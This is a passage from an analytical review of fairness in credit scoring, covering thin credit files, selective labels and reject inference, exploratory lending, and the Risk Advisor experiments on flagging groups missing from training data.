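| Boosted trees, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

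Neither separate models nor importance weighting made a meaningful difference. The separate models also used similar variables in similar ways, so a late payment seems to mean much the same for both groups. This is evidence against a large concept shift.

However, AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't reflect an error that affects everyone in a group equally, like the overprediction for Black law students. Mean squared error does, but it also changed little. For minority applicants, it fell from 0.142 to 0.140 with separate regressions and rose from 0.124 to 0.125 with separate trees. But if the shared regression's predictions for minority applicants had typically been off by 4.5 percentage points, correcting them would lower the mean squared error by only 0.045², or 0.002. The regression could therefore have an error large enough to matter to a lender.

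The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a group is absent, because minority applicants were 23% of the sample, or about 84,000 people. A lender with a few hundred minority applicants might lose much more accuracy by relying on a shared model.

Better prediction technology can make scores more accurate for minority applicants, but it can't close the gap with non-minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson's conclusion that it can't fix the problem holds only for the gap. The boosted trees ranked minority applicants slightly better than the regression ranked non-minority ones, though some of that improvement may come from the extra variables.

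### How much thin files explain

The commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Its AUC was also lower for people with a past default of 90 days or more (0.72) than for people who had never defaulted (0.82).

Blattner and Nelson call a credit file thin if it has fewer than nine accounts over a lifetime or less than ten years of history. By their figures, 43% of minority applicants and 30% of non-minority applicants had thin files. Almost all of the difference comes from thin files with a severe default, which 24% of minority applicants and 11% of non-minority applicants had. Thin files without any default were about equally common in both groups. Among low-income applicants, 69% had thin files.

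They then sorted applicants into nine types of file by thickness, past default and whether the person had a mortgage. If the score had been equally accurate for both groups within each type, the different mix of files would still have produced an AUC gap of 2.5 points between minority and non-minority applicants, or 46% of the 5.4-point gap by this method. The mix explained 53% of the gap between income groups. Both percentages are approximate because the AUC of a whole population isn't an average of the AUCs of its parts.

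The rest of the gap comes mainly from people who had never defaulted. Among those with thin files and no default, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. Among those with thin files and a severe default, the AUCs were closer, at 0.688 and 0.665. The score's accuracy therefore differs more between the two groups when it is predicting a first default.

Blattner and Nelson suggest that the gap arises because minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, which makes a first default harder to foresee. Minority and low-income applicants with clean files were more likely to default later, which fits that explanation. Another possible reason is that minority applicants borrow more from lenders whose reports never reach the main bureaus, but the gap didn't shrink when Blattner and Nelson added payday-loan records from another bureau to their models.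 Error is called irreducible when it remains after researchers have tried the data they have, so some other kind of data might still reduce it.

In the decomposition used for the census models, errors caused by short credit histories count as noise, so a lender can reduce these errors only by learning more about each applicant.

### How noise leads to refusals

Suppose a lender measures creditworthiness in points and wants to lend to people whose true value is at least 60. Groups A and B both have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The score equals the true value plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 10 in group B. The lender's best estimate is

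estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = V / (V + N).

V is the variance of true creditworthiness and N is the variance of the noise. In group A, w is 100/125 = 0.8, and in group B it is 100/200 = 0.5. A noisier score has a smaller w, which keeps the estimate closer to the average.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the score | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Estimate for someone who scores 65 | 62 | 57.5 |
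| Score needed for an estimate of 60 | 62.5 | 70 |
| Refusals among people whose true value is 65 | 31% | 69% |
| The same, if everyone needs a score of 62.5 | 31% | 40% |

The lender requires an estimate of at least 60 for both groups, but refuses good borrowers in group B more than twice as often. This can happen even if the lender doesn't know anyone's race, because a scoring model that has file length as an input will learn to keep its predictions for short files close to their average.

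The last row describes a lender that ignores the difference in noise and requires the same score from everyone. It still refuses more good borrowers in group B and also approves more bad ones. It lends to 19% of group B, although only 16% truly qualify.

Noise can also raise a group's approval rate. If the lender required only 40 points, the average applicant would qualify, so pulling estimates toward the average would help group B. The first rule would then approve 92% of group B and 87% of group A. In Blattner and Nelson's data, lenders refused 63% of minority applicants, so the average applicant was probably below the cutoff and noise was likely to reduce approvals.

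### Who would gain loans from more precise scores

Mortgage lenders also consider information outside the score, such as income and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Blattner and Nelson therefore modeled lenders as combining the score with everything else they know. To estimate how much lenders know, Blattner and Nelson looked at borrowers who barely qualified for approval. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more in those areas shortly before an exam. If ten extra loans lead to three extra defaults, borrowers at the margin have a default rate of 30%. The more this rate exceeds the average borrower's, the better lenders must be at telling risky applicants from safe ones.

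Among minorities, 6.9% of marginal borrowers defaulted, compared with an average of 5.5%. Among non-minorities, 6.3% of marginal borrowers defaulted, compared with an average of 4.2%. These differences are weak evidence by themselves because the standard errors of the marginal rates, 2.6 and 1.8 points, are about as large. The model also uses approval rates and the relation between scores and defaults. It estimates that the standard deviation of the score's noise is 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants, after adjusting for differences in how widely true risk varies within each group.

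Blattner and Nelson then simulated what would happen if the score were as precise for each disadvantaged group as for everyone else.

| | Minority, now | Minority, equal precision | Low income, now | Low income, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Error rate, good risks refused | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Error rate, bad risks approved | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

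Non-minority applicants have an approval rate of 54.5%, so the gap in approvals by minority status falls from about 17 points to 9. Nearly half of the gain goes to good borrowers whom lenders now refuse by mistake. Much of the rest comes from lenders accepting somewhat riskier applicants. In the model, competition keeps lenders' profits at zero, so when better scores screen out more bad loans, lenders can take on this extra risk without losing money. People who get a mortgage today only because their score is too high would lose out.

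Blattner and Nelson summarize the result as a reduction of about half in disparities for disadvantaged groups, but the approval gap for low-income applicants shrinks by less than one point out of 18. Unexpectedly, wrongful refusals become more common for them. The estimates for this group are also the least reliable, because the exams had a weaker effect on lending to low-income borrowers.

Even the 8-point gain for minority applicants is better read as an upper limit on what fuller credit files could achieve, because the simulation makes scores equally precise across groups regardless of why their precision differed. If unstable earnings cause part of the noise, fuller files won't remove that part.

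### What a more flexible model does with the same data

A lender can also switch to a more flexible model without collecting new information. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) studied how this would affect different racial groups. According to their summary of the 2018 draft on the economics site VoxEU, they compared logistic regression with a random forest on about 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. Neither model used race, and both predicted default from facts such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

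The forest gave about 65% of white and Asian borrowers a lower predicted risk than the regression did, but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The forest might infer race from combinations of other facts and use its association with default. Or it might find combinations that predict default for people of any race but are more common in some groups. For example, a regression might give two kinds of borrower a 4% risk because a large loan offsets a high income in its sum. If their true risks are 2% and 6%, a forest can separate them, and predicted risk will rise for a group with more of the borrowers whose true risk is 6%.

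To tell these apart, Fuster and colleagues first added race to the regression, then replaced the regression with a forest that also used race. In the 2018 draft, adding race produced less than 10% of the total improvement in accuracy, so they attribute the unequal effects mainly to flexibility. The exact share depends on the order of the steps, but they reached the same conclusion in either order.

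When Fuster and colleagues simulated the whole market, the random forest had unequal effects on the interest rates approved borrowers would pay, but it benefited disadvantaged groups in decisions about who would get a mortgage.

These results are compatible with those of Blattner and Nelson. Boosted trees improved the ranking of applicants about equally in both groups, while the forest in the other study changed the groups' predicted risks by different amounts. An auditor who checked only AUC would miss that difference in predicted risks.

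### Adding information to thin files

Cash-flow data, the record of deposits and spending in a bank account, could add information that credit files lack. It might show a drop in income before the first missed payment, and it exists for many people who have never borrowed. Blattner and Nelson say it might improve predictions for minority and low-income applicants but do not test it. Some people would have no such data, because 5.4% of US households had no bank account in 2019, according to a federal survey that Kambara cites.

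A useful test would add these data for the same applicants and report accuracy by group, since a new source could improve predictions for everyone but leave the gap unchanged. The payday-loan records show that data on a group's borrowing can seem relevant without narrowing the gap. The test should also include people with no credit accounts, whom Blattner and Nelson's accuracy measure leaves out.

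Giving someone a loan is the other way to fill a thin credit file, but lenders hesitate to do so because the file is thin. Blattner and Nelson point out that a group with less access to credit today will have less informative files tomorrow, which can perpetuate the disparity. An abstract on a Chicago Booth faculty page describes a related model, in which most current non-borrowers would be worth lending to if lenders had full information. In that model, erasing past defaults from credit files sooner would help these people escape the "no history trap", but it would also cause part of the market to unravel because lenders would know less about everyone else.

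## Credit: lenders see repayment only from people they approved

A lender finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. Refused applicants have no repayment record for that loan, so the next scoring model is trained only on approved borrowers. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The law-school records have the same limit because they cover only admitted students. Credit scores are less accurate for people with thin files, and a lender that refuses these applicants may never get the data to score them better.

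Selective labels also hide refusals of people who would have repaid, the error that matters most to applicants. None of those people appear in the repayment records, so the false negative rate among approved borrowers is always zero. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), measuring disparities only among accepted people is naive. A lender can still compare approval rates between groups, but those rates don't show how many refusals were mistakes.

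### Three rounds of lending

Suppose a lender approves any group whose estimated repayment rate is at least 80%. Actually, 90% of established residents and 88% of newcomers to the country would repay, so both groups are above the cutoff. But the lender has had few past borrowers, of whom 82 of 100 established residents and 15 of 20 newcomers repaid. In each round, 1,000 established residents and 200 newcomers apply, and the lender then updates its estimates.

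| Round | Estimate for established residents | Approved / repaid | Estimate for newcomers | Approved | Refused newcomers who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 1,000 / 900 | 75% | 0 | 176 |
| 2 | 89.3% | 1,000 / 900 | 75% | 0 | 176 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 1,000 / 900 | 75% | 0 | 176 |

The estimate for established residents quickly approaches the truth, but the estimate for newcomers is still based on the same 20 loans after the lender has refused 600 people, 528 of whom would have repaid. The lender's results look fine because 90% of its borrowers repay.

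A lender can underestimate a group by chance, without any prejudice. If 88% of a group would repay, there is about an 8% chance that 15 or fewer of its first 20 borrowers do. Underestimates last because they prevent the loans that would correct them, whereas a lender that overestimates a group will lend to it, see the defaults and stop. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) derives a similar result for credit-score cutoffs, which can end up too high if a lender never approves anyone below them.

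In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) found that training loan models on data with this kind of survival bias reduced accuracy only slightly, so overall accuracy may do little to reveal the bias.

### When reweighting can repair the data

If a lender approved one in four applicants with a certain record, importance weighting lets each of those borrowers stand in for four applicants. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, give two conditions under which approved borrowers' outcomes are enough to estimate everyone's risk. With X for the recorded features, D = 1 for approval and Y for the outcome, these are:

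- Selection on observables: D is independent of Y given X. Among people with the same recorded features, those the lender approved are no better or worse risks than those it refused.
- Positivity: P(D = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x. Every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

The newcomers don't meet the second condition, because the lender's rule gives them no chance of a loan. Giving the 20 old records more weight doesn't help either, since 15 out of 20 is 75% at any weight, and without those records there would be nothing to weight.

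Real lending data has gaps of this kind. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) examined 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an online US lender. In 180,903 of them (46%), the applicant's recorded credit score was below the minimum of 660, and none of these people got a loan. The median credit score for Black individuals in the US is 604, according to the figures in the previous section. The two kinds of score may not match exactly, but a cutoff near 660 would probably leave a lender with no repayment data for most Black applicants.

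The first condition fails if the lender acts on information it doesn't record. Suppose loan officers interview the 200 newcomers and approve the 50 who make the best impression. Of those 50, 48 repay, but only 128 of the other 150 would have. Every newcomer has the same features on file, so weighting gives all of them a 96% chance of repayment when the true figure is 88%. This time the error favors the group, but it will cost the lender money and leave some borrowers with debts they can't repay.

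### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Reject inference is the credit industry's term for filling in the missing outcomes of refused applicants. The simplest version labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. Hard cutoff augmentation scores refused applicants with the existing model and labels those below a threshold as defaulters. Parceling divides refused applicants into score bands and assigns each band an assumed default rate, which an analyst can set higher than the rate among approved borrowers with similar scores.

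None of these would help the newcomers. With a hard cutoff at 80%, all 200 in the first round would count as defaulters, and their estimated repayment rate would fall from 75% to 7%. Parceling at the existing estimate would label 150 of the 200 as repaying, so the estimate would stay at 75% but appear to rest on 220 records, even though the outcomes for 200 of them were invented.

*Reject Inference* (2025) describes a continuing dispute in which some researchers attribute any benefit from reject inference to chance and others expect moderate gains. Repayment records can't settle it. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them. Of those borrowers, 169 defaulted. The bank's records would be the same whether 5% or 30% of the other 5,780 applicants would have defaulted. The paper concludes that the data do not identify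 the quantity reject inference is supposed to correct. It also cites newer work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which reject inference raised accuracy over repeated retraining but caused a collapse in recall, the share of actual positive cases the model finds.

The best test uses data from a lender that has approved some people at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues used such data in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. They trained models on 39,579 approved and 18,047 refused applications, each with 2,409 features, and tested them on 1,967 people whom Monedo had approved at random.

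Their own method, bias-aware self-learning, guesses the outcomes of fewer refused applicants than the other methods do. It discards the refused applicants who are most and least similar to approved borrowers, then scores the rest with a logistic regression. It labels only those with the highest and lowest scores, and adds more applicants labelled as defaulters than as repayers. Boosted trees then learn from the enlarged data. The process repeats until estimated performance stops improving.

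| Training method | AUC | Approved loans that go bad |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

(The last column averages over approval rates from 20% to 40%.)

Bias-aware self-learning prevents about 18 bad loans in every 1,000, while most of the other methods barely improve on ignoring refused applicants. The calculated profit gain is at most 2.07 cents per dollar lent, and only if the lender recovers nothing from defaulters.

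The results cover applicants as a whole, and the method is poorly suited to a group the lender never approved. It discards the refused applicants who look least like past borrowers, and they are likely to include much of that group. Kozodoi and colleagues found that this filtering contributed most to the improvement. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* also combines outlier detection with labels for confident cases only, and reports a trade-off between standard accuracy and performance on a measure designed for reject inference.

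Seeing repayment only from approved borrowers distorted the evaluation of models more than their training. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUC from approved borrowers alone, the estimate was typically off by 0.123. Their alternative randomly assigns each refused applicant an outcome, using the default probability from an earlier score, and averages the AUC over many repetitions. This cut the typical error to 0.011. The method still worked in simulations where they corrupted the earlier scores, but it relies on the lender's own estimates of who will default. For the newcomers, it would use a default rate of 25% instead of 12%.

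The financial value of better evaluation is less clear. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate it at up to 5.67 cents per dollar lent, but they also give a figure of $29.27 on a $375 loan, which would be 7.8 cents per dollar.

### Measuring disparities without the missing outcomes

An auditor may want to know whether a lender could treat groups more equally without losing accuracy. Coston and colleagues answer this by searching all models of a given type that perform about as well as the current one. They minimize the disparity between groups, subject to

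loss(new model) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(current model),

where loss is the average prediction error and δ is the tolerated increase, such as 1%. Maximizing instead of minimizing gives the other end of the range. If the current model's disparity is well above the minimum, the lender could reduce it at little cost.

Calculating the loss and some of the disparities requires repayment outcomes, which refused applicants don't have. Coston and colleagues therefore fit a model to funded loans and use its predicted default rates in place of the missing outcomes. In a second version, they also replace the known outcomes with predictions.

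The researchers tested this on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, comparing applicants from disadvantaged regions with everyone else. The bank had funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2% of those loans (fewer than 70) defaulted within five months. Models trained with the predicted outcomes had smaller disparities than the benchmarks and similar AUCs. Testing on funded applicants alone made every method's disparities look smaller than they were among all applicants.

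This is good evidence that testing only on borrowers can mislead, but weaker evidence that the fix works. Coston and colleagues needed outcomes for everyone, so they generated artificial approvals and defaults from models of the recorded features. This guaranteed selection on observables, which might not hold at a bank.

Their range also covers different models under one assumption about refused applicants, whereas Mansouri's 2026 method varies the assumption. It lets refused applicants' odds of default differ by up to a factor of Γ from those of approved borrowers with the same features. If 10% of approved borrowers default and Γ is 3, the rate among similar refused applicants can be anywhere from 3.6% to 25%. Mansouri then calculates the lowest and highest possible values of each model's average error on its worst 5% of cases.

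On the LendingClub data, a logistic regression with extra weight on defaults ranked first of three models among borrowers. It ranked last among all applicants, even with Γ set to 1, which assumes no hidden difference between approved and rejected applicants. But the ranking among all applicants relies on extrapolation for people with credit scores below 660.

Mansouri also hid the outcomes of about 55% of the loans in a set that LendingClub had made, with the choice depending on repayment, and compared the models using the rest. Assuming no hidden difference gave a verdict in all 120 comparisons, but 16 were wrong. With Γ set to its true value of 3, the method got 37 of 60 comparisons right and declared the other 23 undecided. Revealing a well-chosen 16% of the hidden outcomes removed 61% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors, while revealing the same number at random removed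 16%. Mansouri could look up these outcomes because the loans had been made, but a lender has to lend to a refused applicant to observe whether they repay.

### Lending in order to learn

If the lender in the example made 20 experimental loans to newcomers in the first round, about 18 of the borrowers would repay. The estimate would rise to 33 out of 40, or 82.5%, and in the second round the lender would approve all 200.

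Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, argued that lenders in this position should approve some applicants at random. One of their policies approves everyone the current model predicts will be profitable and gives the rest some chance of a loan. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* limits the cost by setting a floor below which nobody gets an experimental loan. The lender then learns nothing about people below the floor, including any group that starts there.

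Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, simulated lending over successive quarters to compare ways of choosing who gets these loans. Each of 20,000 artificial applicants belongs to one of two groups and has features such as salary and city zone. The lender knows everyone's outcome in the first quarter. After that, it sees only the outcomes of its own loans and updates a logistic regression each quarter. It approves clear cases and may reserve 2% to 10% of each quarter for experiments among uncertain ones. The five policies are:

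- make no experimental loans;
- choose uncertain applicants at random;
- favor those with a higher predicted chance of repayment;
- choose at random among people whose 95% confidence interval includes the approval threshold;
- make no separate experiments, but train the model to take account of what refused applicants might have done.

The confidence-interval policy directs loans toward people the lender has little data on. In the newcomer example, 15 repayments out of 20 give an interval of roughly 56% to 94%, which includes the 80% threshold. If the 75% estimate came from 2,000 borrowers instead, the interval would be about 73% to 77%, and the lender would have no reason to experiment.

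Across all the kinds of bias that Lee and colleagues simulated, the confidence-interval policy and the policy that favored likely repayers tended to produce smaller gaps in approval rates than not experimenting. The latter was also the most profitable in nearly every setting. Gaps in false negative rates were less stable, and no policy reliably prevented large ones.

The claims for the fifth policy are harder to accept. The main text presents it as fairer at little or no cost in profit, but in the appendix's wider set of simulations it is consistently the least profitable. It also has the worst disparities when salaries are recorded with a bias against one group. Its training formula doesn't match the idea behind it. With g for the gain on a repaid loan and l for the loss on a default, the formula values refusing someone with repayment probability p at

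p × g − (1 − p) × l,

which is the expected profit from making the loan. If p is 0.9, g is $40 and l is $100, refusing this reliable borrower adds $26 to the total, when it should count as a missed opportunity. The lender can also raise the total by predicting higher repayment among refused applicants, with no outcomes to contradict it.

The simulation also doesn't show how an under-represented group would fare. Group 1 is the advantaged majority in the main text, but the appendix's equations lower its salaries and scores, so it is unclear which group benefits when a gap narrows. None of the listed biases makes one group scarce in the data. The lender also starts with a full quarter of outcomes for everyone, so no group begins almost unobserved, as the newcomers do.

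### Who pays for experimental loans

Of the 1,967 loans Monedo approved at random, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of its normal loans, or about 530 more bad loans than usual. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. If the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes, each default costs it about $220, so the extra defaults would cost about $117,000, or $59 per randomly approved loan. This is only a rough estimate, because the loan terms come from US market statistics, not Monedo's accounts. Approving applicants near the cutoff would cost less than approving them at random, but it would reveal less about everyone else.

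The lender loses money on these defaults, but the borrowers may lose more. Someone who defaults on an experimental loan has a debt and a damaged credit file, while what the lender learns mainly benefits later applicants. If 88% of newcomers repay, most of the 20 in the experiment get a loan they would otherwise have been refused, and two or three default. If only 60% repay, eight default, and the lender's original refusals were right. Smaller loans would limit the harm, though repaying $200 is weak evidence that someone can repay $5,000.

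Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, proved that policies that minimize the total losses incurred while learning place those losses on the most disadvantaged groups when possible. They also derived policies that share the losses fairly and increase the total only slightly. They tested these policies on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for patients of different races and ages, not on loans.

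Random approval also means that two people with identical applications can get different answers, and Lee and colleagues warn that customers may not accept this as fair. The benefits may also take a long time to appear. Lee and colleagues report that in 2019 experiments by Kilbertus and colleagues, random policies didn't overtake fixed rules until about the 50th round. With quarterly rounds, that would take more than twelve years.

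### What public credit data leave out

The German Credit dataset is a standard benchmark for fairness in lending, but it contains no refused applicants. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version that draws on a report by Ulrike Grömping, describes 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975. Borrowers met the terms of 700 loans and broke the terms of the other 300. The sample deliberately includes a much higher share of bad loans than the bank had, so 30% is not the default rate among the bank's borrowers or among everyone who applied.

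The dataset can't be used to compare male and female borrowers because a single variable combines sex with marital status, and single men share a code with women who are not single. The original documentation obscured this problem and also reversed the code for foreign workers. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that, with the code reversed, fewer than 5% of the borrowers would appear to be German.

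Researchers have continued to use the variable. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 310 women and 690 men, numbers that the corrected codes don't support. *First-See-Then-Design* (April 2026) derives sex from the same variable to study disparities between men and women. A method that narrows the gap between these two categories may not narrow a gap between the sexes.

LendingClub's public files include refused applicants but not their outcomes, and some features are measured differently for refused and approved people. A sample like Monedo's, in which the lender approved people it would normally refuse, avoids both problems. Kozodoi and colleagues identify only one earlier group of studies with similar data, a series of papers that Banasik, Crook and their co-authors published between 2003 and 2007.

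## Can uncertainty scores flag the missing group? The Risk Advisor experiments

A lender that won't make experimental loans could still take a second look at the applicants its model is most likely to get wrong. In 2021, Lahoti and colleagues built Risk Advisor, a system that flags such cases. They tested it on census and law-school records after leaving a whole group out of the training data. It predicted the classifiers' mistakes well in both datasets, but it barely distinguished women from men in the census data, even though its training data included no women.

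### A second model that learns from the first one's mistakes

Risk Advisor works with any trained classifier and needs only the classifier's training data and predictions. It labels each training record Z = 1 if the classifier was wrong and Z = 0 if it was right. A second model then learns to predict Z from the person's features. For a new person, this model estimates P, the chance that the classifier is wrong.

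The second model is the ensemble of ten boosted-tree models from the first section, and P is the average of their outputs. The entropy split turns the ten models' disagreement into an epistemic score, which measures uncertainty about whether the classifier is wrong, not about the person's income. Lahoti and colleagues argue that the score still reveals gaps in the training data, because the classifier and the ensemble learn from the same records.

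The second model learns from the same records as the first, so it can also fail on the same groups. In the degree example with concept shift, the classifier misclassifies 75% of the female graduates. The second model was trained only on men, so it gives these women the male graduates' 25% risk of a mistake, and its ten members agree.

The training data left out women in the census experiment and Black students in the law-school experiment, but the test data included them. Lahoti and colleagues trained four classifiers for each experiment: logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest of 1,000 trees, and a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. All results are averages of five runs.

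The experiments compared Risk Advisor with each classifier's own confidence, which is low when its score is close to the decision threshold. For the forest, they used a published measure of uncertainty based on its trees. They also included Trust Score, from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018). Trust Score is a person's distance to the nearest dense cluster of training records in another class, divided by their distance to the nearest dense cluster in the predicted class. If the classifier predicts that a woman is a high earner, and she is 6 units from the nearest cluster of low earners and 2 units from the nearest cluster of high earners, her score is 3.

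Jiang and colleagues found that high scores identified correct predictions, and low scores identified mistakes, with surprisingly high precision. But the score is a ratio of distances, so it doesn't reflect how large they are. If the woman were 60 units from the low earners and 20 from the high earners, she would still score 3, though she would resemble nobody in the training data.

### Predicting mistakes

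In the table below, AUROC is the chance that a random mistake gets a stronger warning than a random correct prediction.

| Data and classifier | Risk Advisor, group in training | Risk Advisor, group left out | Own confidence, group left out | Trust Score, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Census, neural network | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
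| Census, random forest | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Census, support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Law school, logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Law school, neural network | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Law school, random forest | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Law school, support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Leaving the group out changed Risk Advisor's results by at most 0.01. Its advantage over the classifier's own confidence was 0.18 for the forest on census data but only 0.01 for logistic regression and the neural network, so a user of either would gain almost nothing from training a second model.

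These figures cover both groups together, so they don't show whether the warnings work for women. AUROC compares every mistake with every correct prediction. In a sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the error rates Chen and colleagues measured (19.6% for men and 7.8% for women), only 15% of those comparisons would be between two women. If the warnings were no better than chance among women but reached 0.87 in all other comparisons, the overall AUROC would still be 0.81. Testing whether the warnings work for women requires calculating the AUROC among women alone.

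The law-school figures have another possible explanation. An accurate model of bar passage predicts "pass" for nearly everyone, so nearly all of its mistakes involve graduates who fail. Predicting its mistakes is then almost the same task as predicting who fails, and the second model may be predicting failure with a more flexible method. That would be useful to a law school, but it would not mean that the system had detected a gap in the data.

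### Picking out members of the missing group

Researchers widely expect a model to be less certain about groups it has no data on. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) says that a good uncertainty estimate should be higher for an ethnic group or sex that the training data lacks. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats higher epistemic uncertainty for a subgroup as a sign that the subgroup is under-represented. Lee and colleagues add that the uncertainty should fall as the model gains data on similar applicants.

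Lahoti and colleagues tested this expectation with equal numbers of people from the trained group and the missing group. Here AUROC is the chance that a random member of the missing group gets a higher uncertainty score than a random member of the trained group.

| Data and classifier | Risk Advisor's epistemic score | Classifier's own uncertainty | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
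| Women, neural network | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Women, random forest | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Women, support vector machine | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Black students, logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Black students, neural network | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Black students, random forest | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Black students, support vector machine | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

(For the forest, the third column uses the epistemic part of the uncertainty among its own trees.)

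The paper's text says the epistemic score is always above 0.5, but the paper's table gives 0.48 for the support vector machine on census data. The text also says the score beats the classifiers' own confidence on every dataset. The forest's own measure did better on women, at 0.64 against 0.54, possibly because it reflects disagreement about income itself, but it is available only for forests.

The values of 0.42 and 0.45 mean that three of the classifiers were more confident about women than about men. That confidence is largely justified, though Lahoti and colleagues regard it as a failure. Most women in the data are low earners, and models make fewer mistakes about them. A score that predicts mistakes well should therefore rank most women below most men, but picking out women requires the opposite ranking. Among the 1,000 men and 1,000 women above, flagging every man would predict mistakes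 with an AUROC of 0.62 and pick out women with an AUROC of 0.

The epistemic score can also miss women because of how decision trees work. Trees trained only on men gain nothing by splitting on sex, just as they gained nothing by splitting on "wife", so a person's sex adds no disagreement among the ensemble's members. If the file has a column for sex, a simple check for values that never occurred in training would flag every woman.

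Black students were easier to pick out, probably because their test scores and grades differ more from those of white students. In Wightman's data, Black graduates' average law-school grades were 1.2 standard deviations below white graduates'. Such low grades are rarer among white students, so the ensemble has fewer training records with those grades and its members disagree more. But they would disagree just as much about a white student with the same grades. If grades in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, ranking graduates by grades alone, lowest first, would pick out Black graduates with an AUROC of about 0.80, which is better than any score in the table.

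An AUROC of 0.70 is also too low to find most of a small group. Suppose 6% of graduates are Black and a law school reviews the 10% of graduates with the highest epistemic scores. If the scores follow bell curves, the review would include about 27% of the Black graduates, and five out of six people reviewed would be white.

The census results show that a system can predict mistakes well without detecting that half the people it scores belong to a group missing from its training data. In this dataset, that failure probably reduces accuracy only slightly. If the relation between features and income differed more between the sexes, as it does in the degree example, the same system could miss the problem entirely, and its good record at predicting mistakes among men would be falsely reassuring.

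### How the risk score adds up

To predict mistakes, Lahoti and colleagues combine three quantities with equal weight:

risk = P + aleatoric part + epistemic part.

The two uncertainty parts add up to the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the average prediction. The formula therefore reduces to

risk = P + H(P),

and the risk depends on P alone. If all ten members put the chance of a mistake at 0.5, the risk is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If five say 0.1 and five say 0.9, the risk is again 1.5, although the members now disagree strongly. With equal weights, the epistemic part has no influence of its own on the predictions of mistakes.

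The formula also ranks some mistakes in the wrong order.

| Predicted chance of a mistake, P | Entropy, H(P) | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 0.26 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 1.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.07 |

The slope of P + H(P) is 1 + log₂((1 − P)/P), which is zero at P = 2/3. Above that point, the score falls as a mistake becomes more likely. A prediction that is almost certainly wrong scores lower than one with a 50% or even a 26% chance of being wrong.

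This flaw may seldom matter in practice. With only two possible outcomes, a P above 0.5 means that the second model rates the opposite outcome as more likely than the one the classifier predicted, so reversing the prediction would make more sense than issuing a warning. A reasonably good classifier should leave few such cases. A very rigid one, such as the straight boundary that Lahoti and colleagues fitted to two concentric circles of points as a demonstration, could leave many. Below 2/3, the risk score ranks people in the same order as P. AUROC depends only on the order, so the results for predicting mistakes are probably the same as P alone would give.

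Lahoti and colleagues took the idea for the score from Fano's inequality, a result in information theory. For a problem with K classes, it says that

H(Y | X) ≤ H(Z | X) + P(Z = 1 | X) × log₂(K − 1).

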